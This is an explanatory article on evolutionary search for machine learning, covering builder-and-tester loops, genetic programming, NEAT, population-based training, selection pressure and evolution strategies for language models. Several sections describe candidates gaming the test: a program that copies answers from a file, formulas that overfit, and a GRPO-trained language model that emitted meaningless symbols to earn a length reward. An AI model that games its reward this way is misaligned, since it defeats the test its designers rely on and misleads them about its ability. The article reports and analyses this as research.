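# Evolutionary search for machine learning models: how builder and tester loops work, and how candidates come to game the test

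## What is a builder and tester loop?

Evolutionary search is a family of methods for finding programs, formulas, designs and trained models. A computer generates many possible solutions, scores each one on a test, discards most of the poor ones, makes new ones from the rest and repeats the process. The idea comes from Darwin's theory of natural selection. Engineers use it when they can measure how good a solution is but cannot write down the steps that would produce one. For example, they can measure how close a robot came to a ball without knowing which motor commands would get it there.

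Two pieces of software share the work. The *builder* makes the solutions. The *tester*, or evaluator, runs each one and returns a number, the *fitness score*. A *candidate* is one solution under test, whether it is a formula, a program or the full set of weights (the adjustable numbers) in a neural network. The *population* is the set of candidates that the computer keeps at one time as possible parents for new ones. The loop then has four steps:

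1. Make candidates. The builder fills the first population, usually at random.
2. Score them. The tester runs every candidate and records its fitness score.
3. Keep the best. This step is *selection*: candidates with better scores have a better chance of staying in the population and becoming parents.
4. Change them and repeat. The builder makes new candidates by *mutation*, a random change to one parent, or by *crossover*, which combines parts of two parents. The new candidates go to the tester.

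The loop ends when a candidate reaches a score that the designers set in advance, or when the computing budget runs out.

*What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?*, a chapter of Eiben and Smith's textbook on the field, stresses that individual candidates don't learn or change during the search; only the population changes. Eiben and Smith also explain that selection usually involves some chance because a search that always takes the current best can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that is better than all similar ones but well short of the best available. Weak candidates therefore often keep a small chance of becoming parents. Mutation and crossover have to suit the way candidates are represented. For example, flipping a 0 to a 1 works on a string of bits but makes no sense for a formula. Selection works the same way for any representation because it uses only the fitness score, which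 is why Eiben and Smith write that the scoring function "defines what improvement means".

Researchers arrived at this loop several times. According to *Intelligent Computing* (2022), Alan Turing coined the phrase "genetic or evolutionary search" in 1948, and Hans Bremermann had run computer experiments with this kind of search by 1962. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, describe three groups that then developed the idea in the 1960s with different aims. Lawrence Fogel, in the United States, wanted to create artificial intelligence. He evolved finite state machines, abstract devices that turn a sequence of input symbols into output symbols, and scored them on how well they predicted the next input. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, in Germany, wanted to solve difficult engineering problems, mostly experimental ones. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*,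 dates their first work to 1964 and 1965. John Holland offered his genetic algorithms, which encode candidates as strings, as a general model of adaptation. In 1992 John Koza's genetic programming applied the loop to whole programs, stored as trees. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) credits him with laying the foundation for symbolic regression, the automatic search for a formula that fits a set of data. The groups had little contact until the early 1990s. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, describe their methods as "dialects" of one technology.

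### A worked example

Symbolic regression is easy to follow on paper. Suppose someone has five measurements: when x is −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, y is 3, 1, 1, 3 and 7. The task is to find a formula for y. The tester works out what a candidate formula gives at each of the five points and adds up the sizes of the misses. The formula x + 2 gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it misses by 3, 0, 1, 0 and 3, for a total error of 7. The total error is the fitness score here, and lower is better. (More often a high score is the good one, and a minus sign converts one kind into the other.)

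The population holds four formulas. After each round of testing, the best two stay, and the builder makes one new formula by mutation and one by crossover.

| Generation | Candidate | Origin | Total error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 2 | random | 7 | kept |
| 1 | x² + 3 | random | 10 | kept |
| 1 | 5 | random | 14 | discarded |
| 1 | x | random | 15 | discarded |
| 2 | x² + 1 | mutation of x² + 3 (the 3 becomes a 1) | 6 | kept |
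| 2 | x + 2 | from generation 1 | 7 | kept |
| 2 | x + 3 | crossover: x + 2 takes the 3 from x² + 3 | 8 | discarded |
| 2 | x² + 3 | from generation 1 | 10 | discarded |
| 3 | x + x² + 1 | crossover: x + 2 takes all of x² + 1 in place of its 2 | 0 | search stops |
| 3 | x² + 1 | from generation 2 | 6 | |
| 3 | x + 2 | from generation 2 | 7 | |
| 3 | x² − 1 | mutation of x² + 1 (the plus becomes a minus) | 10 | |

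The best error falls from 7 to 6 to 0. No formula in the first generation was close to right. The data follow a curve and x + 2 is a straight line, but the search kept x + 2 because the other three formulas were worse, and its x became part of the answer. The last mutation made its formula worse, which does little harm to the search as long as some other child is an improvement.

The random choices in this table are convenient ones. The target formula comes from *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a page from Koza's company, where four random formulas lead to x² + x + 1 after one generation. The tester in that example measures the area between each candidate's curve and the target curve for x between −1 and 1, and the four starting formulas score from 0.67 (best) to 2.67 (worst). The page says such quick success is not typical. Practical runs use thousands or millions of candidates.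 Crossover produces about 90% of each new generation, plain copying about 8% and mutation about 1%.

The formula could still be wrong even though its error on the five points is 0. To check, the designers can use a *held-out test*, a set of cases that the search never uses for scoring. Suppose they also measured y at x = 3 and x = −3 and got 13 and 7. The formula x² + x + 1 gives exactly those values, so its gain on the search's own test also appears on the held-out test. This is called *transfer*.

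### Builder bot and teacher bot

CGP Grey explained the loop for a general audience in a 2017 YouTube video. A MetaFilter thread, *May the bots have mercy on us all* (2017), linked to the video and a shorter footnote video on 18 December of that year. In the main video, transcribed in STEM GENE's *How machines Learn*, the task is to tell pictures of bees from pictures of the number three. People can do this at a glance, but they cannot write the rule down for a computer, so a programmer writes two simpler programs. The "builder bot" wires up "student bots" almost at random. The "teacher bot" cannot tell a bee from a three either, and only grades the student bots, using a stock of photos and an answer key.

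The builder copies and alters the students with the best grades and discards the rest. The early survivors are only lucky, but as the average grade rises, so does the grade a student needs to survive. With thousands of students, a million questions and as many rounds as necessary, the loop eventually produces a student that sorts new photos fairly well, although nobody can explain how its wiring does it.

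Grey acknowledges that the winning student is useless with videos and fails on photos turned upside down. The people in charge cannot explain its mistakes to it. They can only make the test longer and add more of the questions that the best students get wrong, which Grey says is why companies are so keen to collect data.

### Breeding and gradient descent

The main video wrongly describes how most modern networks are made, and Grey corrected it in the footnote. The subtitles on VoiceTube read, "No infinite warehouse. Just one student". The teacher bot still tests the student, but a "Dial Adjustment Bot" replaces the builder. Each dial sets the sensitivity of one connection in the student's head. After each photo, the bot turns every dial slightly up or down to bring the student's answer closer to the right one, much as a person tunes a radio by listening for a clearer signal.

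The technical name for this is gradient descent. Its designers choose an error function, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates the derivative of the error with respect to each weight, in other words how much the error would change if that weight grew slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × derivative

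The five data points can illustrate this as well, using the formula x² + x + c with c starting at 3. The formula misses every point by c − 1, so the squared misses add up to 5(c − 1)². The derivative of that sum is 10(c − 1), which is 20 at c = 3. With a step size of 0.05, c moves to 2, then to 1.5, then to 1.25, and keeps getting closer to 1. There is only one candidate throughout, and none of the steps are random.

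Gradient descent therefore needs a differentiable objective, which means that the error must vary smoothly with the weights and the computer must be able to calculate the slope. A test that reports only pass or fail provides almost no guidance, since a tiny change in one weight usually doesn't change the result. Gradient descent also has no slope to follow from x + 2 to x + x² + 1, because that change replaces a number with a piece of formula. A designer could get round this by fixing the form ax² + bx + c and using gradient descent to set the three numbers, but the designer would then have chosen the form of the answer in advance.

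Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, with no derivatives. The textbook *Neuroevolution* (2025), by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, gives an example for neural networks in its *Introduction*. The computer tries 100 random sets of weights on a task, keeps the best 20, replaces the other 80 with mutated recombinations of those 20, and tests again. The next chapter, *The Basics*, describes tasks where a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it, which makes any estimate of the gradient unreliable. It compares this to getting a low yearly bonus with no indication why.

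Evolutionary search takes a lot of computing time. Eiben and Schoenauer estimate that scoring the candidates takes up 99% of that time in most real problems. Gradient descent works out which way to adjust every weight in a single calculation, and this advantage is why it has mostly been the method used for large networks. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues still describe backpropagation as the typical way to train language models in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025).

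Grey suspected in 2017 that breeding would come back as computers grew more powerful, and there is now some evidence for that. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary method to adjust all the weights of existing language models, the largest of which had 8 billion. Their method adds random noise to copies of the model's weights, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the noise that scored well. A population of 30 was enough. On an arithmetic puzzle, one model with 3 billion weights went from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the best result from reinforcement learning, the usual gradient-based method for this stage, was 32.5%. These models had already been trained with gradient descent, but Sarkar and colleagues used a related method to train a language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576. Both methods differ from Grey's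 warehouse because they combine the scores of the whole population into a single update of one model.

### What the score leaves out

The designers of a search want candidates to have some *intended ability*, such as recognising bees or reproducing the rule behind a set of measurements. The test only samples that ability. In the worked example it checks five points, and many formulas besides x² + x + 1 pass. One of them is x² + x + 1 + x(x − 1)(x + 1)(x − 2)(x + 2). At each test point one of the factors in the added product is zero, so the product is zero and the total error is still 0. At x = 3 the product is 120, so the formula gives 133 instead of 13.

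This is *overfitting*, in which a candidate fits the particular test cases so closely that its performance on other cases suffers or fails to improve. A held-out test at x = 3 shows that the bad formula is wrong. Grey's remedy, a longer test, also works up to a point. If the designers add x = 3 to the search's own test, the bad formula fails, but multiplying the added expression by (x − 3) gives another bad formula that passes at all six points.

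A candidate can also score well because of some feature of the test. Suppose the candidates are programs, and the five correct answers sit in a file that the programs can open. A program that copies the answers from the file has a total error of 0 but contains no formula. *Gaming the test* means scoring well because of a feature of the test, without the intended ability. The term doesn't imply intent, since random changes could produce the copying program, and selection would keep it for its score like any other candidate.

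The measure may also differ from what people want. Grey's second example is a video site that grades its student bots on how long users keep watching. Viewing time is easy to record, and a bot that raises it survives whether or not users are glad they stayed.

Eiben and Schoenauer note that the fitness function is very often the only information the algorithm has about the problem. The tester gives a 0 to the correct formula, the formula that goes wrong at x = 3 and the program that copies the answers, so selection has no basis for choosing among them.

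## How do genetic programming, neuroevolution and population-based training work?

Researchers have used a loop of building, testing and selecting to evolve whole programs, the wiring of neural networks, the settings of a training run and the billions of weights in a language model. These algorithms differ in what the builder varies, what the tester scores and what survives into the next round.

### Genetic programming

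Genetic programming evolves trees whose branching points hold operations such as + and ×, and whose branches end in inputs such as x or constants such as 3. The designers supply the operations, inputs and constants, and the builder fills the first population with random trees made from them. Every operation has to accept whatever value another branch passes up to it. Division would otherwise fail when the divisor is zero, so many systems define division by zero as 1.

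Genetic programming often selects parents by tournament, which draws a few candidates at random and makes the best one a parent. *Subtree crossover* picks a random point in each of two parents and swaps the branches that start at those points. The asterisks below mark the chosen points.

```
Parent A: (x + 1) × x          Parent B: (x × x) + 3

        ×                              +
       / \                            / \
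      +*  x                          ×   3*
     / \                            / \
    x   1                          x   x
```

The swap gives 3 × x and (x × x) + (x + 1). On the five measurements from the worked example, the parents have total errors of 5 and 10, while the children have 15 and 0, so one child is worse than both parents and the other fits the measurements exactly. Both children are valid formulas because every branch of a tree is a complete expression. Cutting two lines of program text at random places and joining the pieces would usually produce nonsense. Mutation relies on the same property when it replaces a random branch with a new, randomly generated one.

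Programs evolved this way tend to keep growing long after their scores have stopped improving. This is called *bloat*. The extra material often looks like the last term of x² + x + 1 + (x − x) × (x × 3), which contributes nothing, however large it gets, because x − x is always zero.

Bloat has at least two explanations. One is that useless code protects a program's children. Almost any swap damages a compact formula, but a swap inside the useless part of a padded one doesn't change its score, so padded parents have more children that survive. The other is that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a search that moves among programs with equal scores will mostly find long ones. The two explanations are compatible, and both predict that programs will grow even when their scores don't improve.

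Bloat wastes computing time and makes the result hard to read. Koza limited his trees to 17 levels. Another remedy is to add a penalty to the score for each node of the tree (each operation, input or constant). The correct formula above, (x × x) + (x + 1), has 7 nodes, so at 0.1 per node it scores 0.7, and the padded version with 15 nodes scores 1.5. The penalty has to be small, because at 3 per node the correct formula scores 21 and the wrong formula x + 2 scores 16 (an error of 7 plus 9 for its three nodes), so the search would select the wrong one.

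### Neuroevolution and NEAT

Neuroevolution applies the loop to neural networks. In its simplest form, as in the earlier example with 100 sets of weights, the designers fix the wiring and evolve only the weights. Mutation adds a small random amount to each weight. This can work for fairly large networks. Qiu and colleagues cite genetic algorithms that evolved models with up to about four million weights using only mutation.

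Crossover is harder to use here because the same network can be written down in several ways. Suppose two robot controllers each have one unit that detects walls on the left and one that detects walls on the right, but they store these units in opposite orders. A child that takes its first unit from one parent and its second from the other may get two left-wall detectors and no right-wall detector, leaving it unable to steer even though both parents could.

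In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves a neural network's wiring along with its weights. The first networks are as small as possible, with inputs connected directly to outputs. Mutation can change a weight, add a connection or insert a new unit in the middle of an existing connection. When a unit is inserted, the connection into it gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network at first behaves almost as it did before.

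Each new connection receives a number from a running counter, and its copies keep that number in later generations. The builder uses these history markers to identify which parts of two networks have the same origin. Suppose one parent has connections 1, 2, 3 and 5, and a better-scoring parent has 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The child inherits each of connections 1 to 3 from a randomly chosen parent. It inherits 4, 6 and 7 from the better-scoring parent and leaves out 5.

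A new unit or connection usually lowers the score at first, since its weights have had no time to adapt. Ordinary selection would therefore remove most new structures within a generation or two. NEAT sorts the networks into species by the number of unmatched markers and the average difference between matching weights. It then divides each network's score by the size of its species. A score of 10 in a species of 20 becomes 0.5, while a newcomer's score of 4 in a species of 2 becomes 2.

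Stanley and Miikkulainen tested these parts by removing them one at a time. The task was to balance two poles on a moving cart. The full method needed about 3,600 evaluations. Without species, it needed about 25,600 and failed in a quarter of the runs. When it started from random wiring instead of minimal networks, it needed about 23,000. Both parts therefore mattered a great deal on this task, which is small by present standards.

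### Architectures, learning algorithms and merged models

For larger networks, researchers used evolution to choose the architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations) and gradient descent to set the weights. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google took this approach in regularized evolution, which they published in 2018. Each candidate was a design for an image classifier. The tester scored it by training a small network of that design and measuring its accuracy on validation images, which were kept out of the training set.

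The population held 100 designs. At each step the computer drew 25 at random and copied the best of them with one small change, such as replacing an operation or rerouting an input. The child joined the population and the oldest design left it, whatever its score.

Discarding designs by age guards against luck. Training is noisy, so a mediocre design sometimes scores high by chance. If the search always removed the worst design, a lucky one could stay for good and fill the population with its children. When the search removes the oldest design instead, a design can last only through descendants that score well in their own training runs.

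AutoML-Zero, from an overlapping Google team in 2020, used removal by age to evolve the learning algorithm itself. Each candidate was a program with three parts, which prepared the memory, made predictions and learned from each example. The builder started with empty programs and inserted, deleted or altered simple mathematical instructions. The tester ran each program on small tasks, such as distinguishing two kinds of tiny picture, and measured its accuracy on examples it had not learned from. The search rediscovered linear regression and later a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. Its best algorithm classified about 84% of held-out pictures correctly, compared with about 82% for a two-layer network designed by hand. All of these edits were random, whereas a language model writes the edits in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which a later section covers.

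Evolution can also combine models that other people have already trained. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics in English. All three descended from the same base model, so their weights matched up one to one. One version of the search varied how much each parent contributed to each layer. Another varied the order in which data passed through layers from different parents. The fitness score was accuracy on mathematics problems in Japanese, and the search kept the highest-scoring combinations. On a separate set of problems, the model with blended weights got 52% right, compared with 30% for the best parent. The merging used no gradient descent, and the search set a modest number of mixing values rather than seven billion weights.

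### Population-based training

Gradient descent has settings that someone must choose, such as the step size. These settings are called hyperparameters, and the best values often change as training goes on. Population-based training tunes them during the run. As *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) sets out the method, several copies of a network train in parallel with different settings, and the computer compares them at intervals:

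1. Each copy trains by gradient descent for a while.
2. The tester scores each copy, usually on validation data.
3. A copy that has fallen behind discards its own weights and settings and takes over those of a better copy ("exploit").
4. The builder changes the copied settings slightly ("explore"), and training continues.

Suppose one copy reaches 60% accuracy with a step size of 0.001 and another reaches 70% with 0.0005. The weaker copy takes the stronger one's weights and step size, multiplies the step size by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training with 0.0004 or 0.0006. Gradient descent does all the learning inside each copy, while selection determines which weights continue and with which settings.

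The method is greedy because it judges copies by their scores at the time of the comparison. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), this can produce worse networks than a good schedule set by hand, which often keeps the step size high for much of the training and lowers it late.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) tried the method on language models. The main experiment trained eight copies of a model with 4 billion weights on logic puzzles for 66 hours. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and training makes successful answers more likely. The copies were ranked by their scores on only 229 validation puzzles, so luck could easily affect the ranking. A copy therefore lost its weights only if it was in the bottom quarter and far behind the leader. A copy that lagged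 less kept its weights and only had its settings changed.

The baseline was eight independent runs that used the same computing time. The table lists accuracy on 998 puzzles not used for selection.

| Starting settings | Measure | Independent runs | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully tuned | average of all eight | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Carefully tuned | best run, chosen on validation | 78.0% | 78.1% |
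| Poor | average of all eight | 40.9% | 76.4% |
| Poor | best run, chosen on validation | 45.9% | 76.7% |

The advantage is very large when the starting settings are poor, and it carries over to the held-out test. It nearly disappears with good settings for anyone who needs only one model, because the best of eight independent runs did almost as well. Copying without changing the settings reached 70.1% from the poor start, so copying accounts for most of the recovery. On another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues used the population's final settings unchanged in new runs. These runs beat the original baseline but not the population, so the gain did not come only from finding better starting settings.

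### Evolution strategies

The oldest evolution strategies, from the 1960s, compared one parent with one child and kept the better of the two. The modern version scores n noisy copies of a single parent, as in the language-model experiments described earlier, and then moves the parent by a weighted sum of the noise:

new weights = old weights + a × (1/(n·s)) × (F₁e₁ + F₂e₂ + … + Fₙeₙ)

Here each eᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidate i has the parent's old weights plus s × eᵢ, where s sets the size of the perturbation. Fᵢ is the candidate's fitness score, and a is the step size. The search then discards the candidates and keeps only the updated parent.

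The formula x² + bx + c can show one step. Let the score be minus the sum of the squared misses on the five measurements, which works out as −10(b − 1)² − 5(c − 1)². The parent has b = 0 and c = 3 and scores −30. With s = 0.1 and four perturbations, the tester returns these scores:

| Noise e for b and c | Candidate (b, c) | Score F | F × noise for b | F × noise for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.1, 3.1 | −30.15 | −30.15 | −30.15 |
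| +1, −1 | 0.1, 2.9 | −26.15 | −26.15 | +26.15 |
| −1, +1 | −0.1, 3.1 | −34.15 | +34.15 | −34.15 |
| −1, −1 | −0.1, 2.9 | −30.15 | +30.15 | +30.15 |
| Sum | | | +8 | −8 |

Dividing by n × s, which is 0.4, gives +20 for b and −20 for c. With a = 0.05, b rises by 1 and c falls by 1, so the new parent is x² + x + 2. It scores −5, while the best of the four candidates scored −26.15. The search used the candidates to find a direction, then moved much further in that direction than any of them had.

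The values +20 and −20 are exactly the derivatives of the score because the noise in this example is balanced. In practice, the noise is random, so the sum in the formula gives only a rough estimate. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), this estimate points, on average, up the slope of a smoothed score, which is the mean score of all the models in a cloud around the parent. The smoothing lets the method use a pass-or-fail test, where a single model's score has no useful slope.

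Qiu and colleagues made two changes for language models. They subtract the population's average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation, which would turn the four scores above into 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. They also absorb the factor 1/s into the step size. To save memory, they store only the seed of the random number generator for each candidate instead of a copy of the model. The computer regenerates the same noise from the seed, adds it to the weights one layer at a time, and subtracts it again after the test.

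### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The main task was Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the earlier results, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO. The smallest model went from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution strategies and never got above 0.5% with reinforcement learning.

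Sarkar and colleagues extended the method to a model with 14 billion weights. Their system, EGGROLL, generates the noise for each candidate from far fewer random numbers. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights and would normally need as many random numbers. EGGROLL draws two lists of 4,096 numbers and multiplies them together to fill the whole grid, which makes training with large populations about a hundred times faster. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, the 14-billion-weight model had improved from 13% to 30% on one competition mathematics test and from 7% to 33% on another. GRPO needed too much memory to run at that size on their equipment, so there is no direct comparison.

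Sarkar and colleagues trained a very small language model from scratch. With the largest population, it predicted text slightly better than a comparable network trained by gradient descent, but training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, later reduced the computation further by testing each direction of noise once instead of twice. With equal running time and models of up to 14 billion weights, their version did better than the original in eleven of fourteen settings and significantly worse in none.

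The advantage over reinforcement learning is less secure. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu's code against another implementation of GRPO and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons. The two groups tested two of the same models on Countdown:

| Model | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
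|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The two sets of experiments differ most in their results for GRPO, whose scores are roughly four times as high in one set as in the other for the first model and more than twice as high for the second. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation, the settings or the way accuracy was measured could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a large part of the original lead seems to come from a weak baseline.

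Later comparisons found smaller differences, in both directions. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on four separate tasks, and evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Ba and colleagues gave both methods equal computing power and trained three models on school mathematics. Averaged over six benchmarks, GRPO was 1.2 to 1.4 points better when the model had one attempt at each question, while evolution strategies were 1.0 to 3.4 points better when it had 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. In the largest of the three models, single-attempt accuracy fell slightly after training with evolution strategies, from 60.1% to 59.6%. Researchers from Qiu's laboratory also report an advantage for evolution strategies over many attempts in *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026).

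Researchers also disagree about whether evolution strategies make a model forget other abilities. Abdi and colleagues used them to train a model on Countdown and also tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The Countdown score levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. GRPO caused no such decline. Ba and colleagues reply that this was one model, one task and a small training set, and that overfitting to the training examples explains the decline better. In their own experiments, other abilities mostly survived. Hoy and colleagues trained on four tasks in a row and got a mixed result. Evolution strategies lowered general knowledge by 3.7 points but improved instruction following by 2.2, while GRPO raised general knowledge by 0.8 points and reduced instruction following by 1.3. The risk looks real, especially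 in long runs, but it depends on the task and on when training stops.

### Why thirty candidates are enough

Earlier researchers used populations in the thousands for networks with at most a few million weights, so thirty random directions should reveal very little about a space with billions of dimensions. Qiu and colleagues left this as an open question, and Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues have since offered an answer in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026).

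During much of the training, all 30 candidates scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. The proposed explanation is that a trained model sits near the top of a hill, where noise of a given size does about the same damage in every direction, but slightly less in directions that lead uphill. The weighted sum depends on the differences between candidates, so it can move the parent uphill even when every candidate scores worse.

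In a simple mathematical model with d weights, n candidates and step size a, each update moves the parent a distance of about a in the useful direction and about a × √(d/n) in directions irrelevant to the task. For 7 billion weights and 30 candidates, the irrelevant movement is about 15,000 times the useful movement. Adding candidates shrinks only the irrelevant movement, so once that is too small to hurt the score, more candidates bring no further gain. When Dailey and colleagues measured this on Sudoku puzzles with a 7-billion-weight model, the gain per update levelled off at about 30 candidates.

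The same calculation explains the large weight changes that other groups have measured. Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did while reaching similar accuracy, and that this movement closely matched a random walk.

Larger models seem to need smaller populations. Ba and colleagues compared populations of 16 and 64 candidates on school mathematics, where the reward is close to the fraction of problems solved. After 300 updates, the smaller population's reward was 0.035 lower for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but only 0.003 lower for one with 3 billion.

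### Does the method game the reward less often?

Qiu and colleagues also saw gaming with GRPO but not with evolution strategies. They trained a 7-billion-weight model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so an answer could score well without being correct or even containing words. With GRPO, the model sometimes produced a few meaningless symbols, which earned a good reward. The researchers stopped this by adding a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. With evolution strategies, they saw no such answers in four runs at each of two settings, although they used no penalty and the rewards were similar.

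They give two reasons. First, GRPO makes a random choice at every word, so it has many chances to find a symbol that earns a high reward, and training then reinforces it. Evolution strategies randomize the weights instead, and each perturbed model answers without random choices. Second, evolution strategies smooth the reward by raising the average score of many perturbed models, and a trick that works only for one exact set of weights adds little to that average.

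This is thin evidence for a general claim, because it comes from one model and one very simple reward, and the critical replies tested accuracy and forgetting but not gaming. Part of the supporting evidence has also weakened. Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did, but when Hoy and colleagues trained on several tasks in a row, evolution strategies changed the model's behaviour on the other tasks more than GRPO did.

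The Sudoku results also complicate the argument about smoothing. If all 30 neighbours of a good model score worse than it does, genuine solutions can be fragile too, so fragility alone does not distinguish them from tricks. Some tricks are also robust. If every model in the cloud earns a high reward by printing symbols, the average reward is also high, and it does not push the update away from the trick.

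## How does the strength of selection shape the result?

*Selection pressure* is how strongly a better score raises a candidate's chance of being kept and copied. Without it, the population drifts at random, but when it is very strong, copies of one early leader fill the population and leave little variation for the search to use. Designers set the pressure mainly through the rule that picks the parents.

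### Choosing the parents

*Truncation selection* ranks the population by score and breeds only from a fixed share at the top. The worked example used it to keep two formulas out of four.

*Fitness-proportional selection* gives each candidate a chance of being selected equal to its score divided by the sum of all the scores. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) describes the usual implementation, a roulette wheel on which each candidate's slice is proportional to its chance. Candidates with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If the tester adds 100 to every score, all four chances lie between 24.6% and 25.4%, and selection has almost no effect even though the order is the same. Selection weakens similarly late in a search, when most candidates score about equally well.

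In *tournament selection*, as used in genetic programming, each parent is the best of k randomly drawn candidates. A larger k makes selection stronger. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding 100 to all of them does not affect selection.

The rule for removing candidates can also add selection pressure. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, studied Genitor, an algorithm that adds one child at a time and always deletes the worst candidate. Because the best candidate is never deleted, its copies would at first multiply by about 2.7 each generation even if Genitor picked parents at random, whereas tournaments of two only double them.

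### Measuring the pressure

One measure of selection strength is the *selection differential*, the average score of the chosen parents minus the average score of the whole population. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores gives the *selection intensity*, which Cantú-Paz uses in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps* to compare selection rules across different tests.

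If scores follow a normal distribution, the selection intensity of a tournament of k candidates is the expected value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. For k = 2 this is 1/√π, or about 0.56, so the winner is on average 0.56 standard deviations better than the population. The intensity rises to 1.16 for k = 5 and 1.54 for k = 10. It grows more slowly as tournaments get larger, and going from 10 candidates to 100 adds about as much as going from 2 to 10. For truncation selection, a table for animal breeders in Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix* gives an intensity of 1.755 for keeping the top 10% and 2.665 for keeping the top 1%.

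Good parents don't guarantee equally good children. Animal and plant breeders estimate the improvement with the *breeder's equation*:

gain = heritable share × selection differential

Suppose the scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Ten-way tournaments choose parents that average 65.4, a differential of 15.4. If parents pass on 30% of that advantage, the children average 54.6. With two-way tournaments, the differential is 5.6 and the children average 51.7. Children don't inherit their parents' luck on a noisy test, which is one reason winners' scores can overstate their ability.

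The equation is only a rough guide here. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations*, points out that it relies heavily on a normal distribution of the parents' genotypes, which nobody can observe directly. In evolutionary search, most random mutations also do harm, which pulls the children's average down further.

A second measure is the *takeover time*. Goldberg and Deb start with one copy of the best candidate in a population of N and apply selection alone, without mutation or crossover. They then calculate how many generations pass before the best candidate fills all but one of the places. For tournaments the derivation is short:

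1. Let Q be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best candidate. At the start, Q = 1 − 1/N.
2. A tournament produces some other winner only if all k entrants come from that share, which has probability Qᵏ. Each generation therefore raises Q to the power k.
3. After t generations, Q is (1 − 1/N) raised to the power kᵗ, which is close to e^(−kᵗ/N).
4. Takeover happens when Q falls to 1/N. This requires kᵗ to be about N × ln N, which gives

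takeover time ≈ (ln N + ln ln N) / ln k

For a population of 1,000, the numerator is 6.91 + 1.93 = 8.84. Dividing by ln 2 gives about 13 generations, and dividing by ln 10 gives about 4. With two-way tournaments, the best candidate holds only about 3% of the places after five generations, but 64% after ten and almost all of them after thirteen.

Fitness-proportional selection is far slower. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 6,900 generations for the same population, because the top candidates differ so little in score.

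A real search takes longer than the takeover time because it also has to build the best candidate. In a simple test used by Cantú-Paz, candidates are strings of 500 bits and the score is the number of ones. The predicted number of generations to convergence is (π/2) × √500 divided by the selection intensity, which gives about 62 for two-way tournaments and 23 for ten-way tournaments. His experiments agreed well with such predictions.

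### What strong selection costs

Faster convergence leaves less time to explore. The last column of the table shows the share of a very large population that does not become a parent in one round of selection, as Motoki calculated in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*.

| Tournament size | Winner's advantage, in standard deviations | Takeover time for 1,000 candidates, in generations | Candidates never selected in one round |
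|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 0 | – | 37% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 12.8 | 43% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.5 | 61% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8 | 73% |

Selection rules with the same intensity can destroy different amounts of diversity. Keeping the top 15% gives parents an advantage of about 1.55 standard deviations, almost the same as a ten-way tournament, but it leaves 85% of the population without children, compared with 73% for the tournament. Cantú-Paz therefore suggests that, between two rules of equal intensity, designers should prefer the one that leaves more variety in the scores.

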